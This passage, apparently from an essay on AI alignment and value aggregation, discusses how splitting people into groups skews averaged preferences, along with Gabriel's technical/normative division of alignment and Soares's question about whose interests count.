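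The choice of groups also matters. If researchers split the 70% into two groups with identical opinions, for example by age, the average over groups becomes (8 + 8 + 3) / 3 ≈ 6.3, and X wins again, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Some ways of dividing people are better than others, but arguing for one means making a moral claim about who deserves separate representation.

Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to build systems that reliably follow certain values or principles, and a normative part, which values or principles they should follow. Because people disagree about values, he looks for principles that treat people fairly and that they could widely support. Accurate predictions for separate groups could help by showing when a principle popular overall is unacceptable to a minority, but whether that minority should have a veto would still be a normative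 question.

Soares asks whether children, animals and future people should count too. Surveys of adults help little with any of these groups, and no one can ask future people what they would accept.
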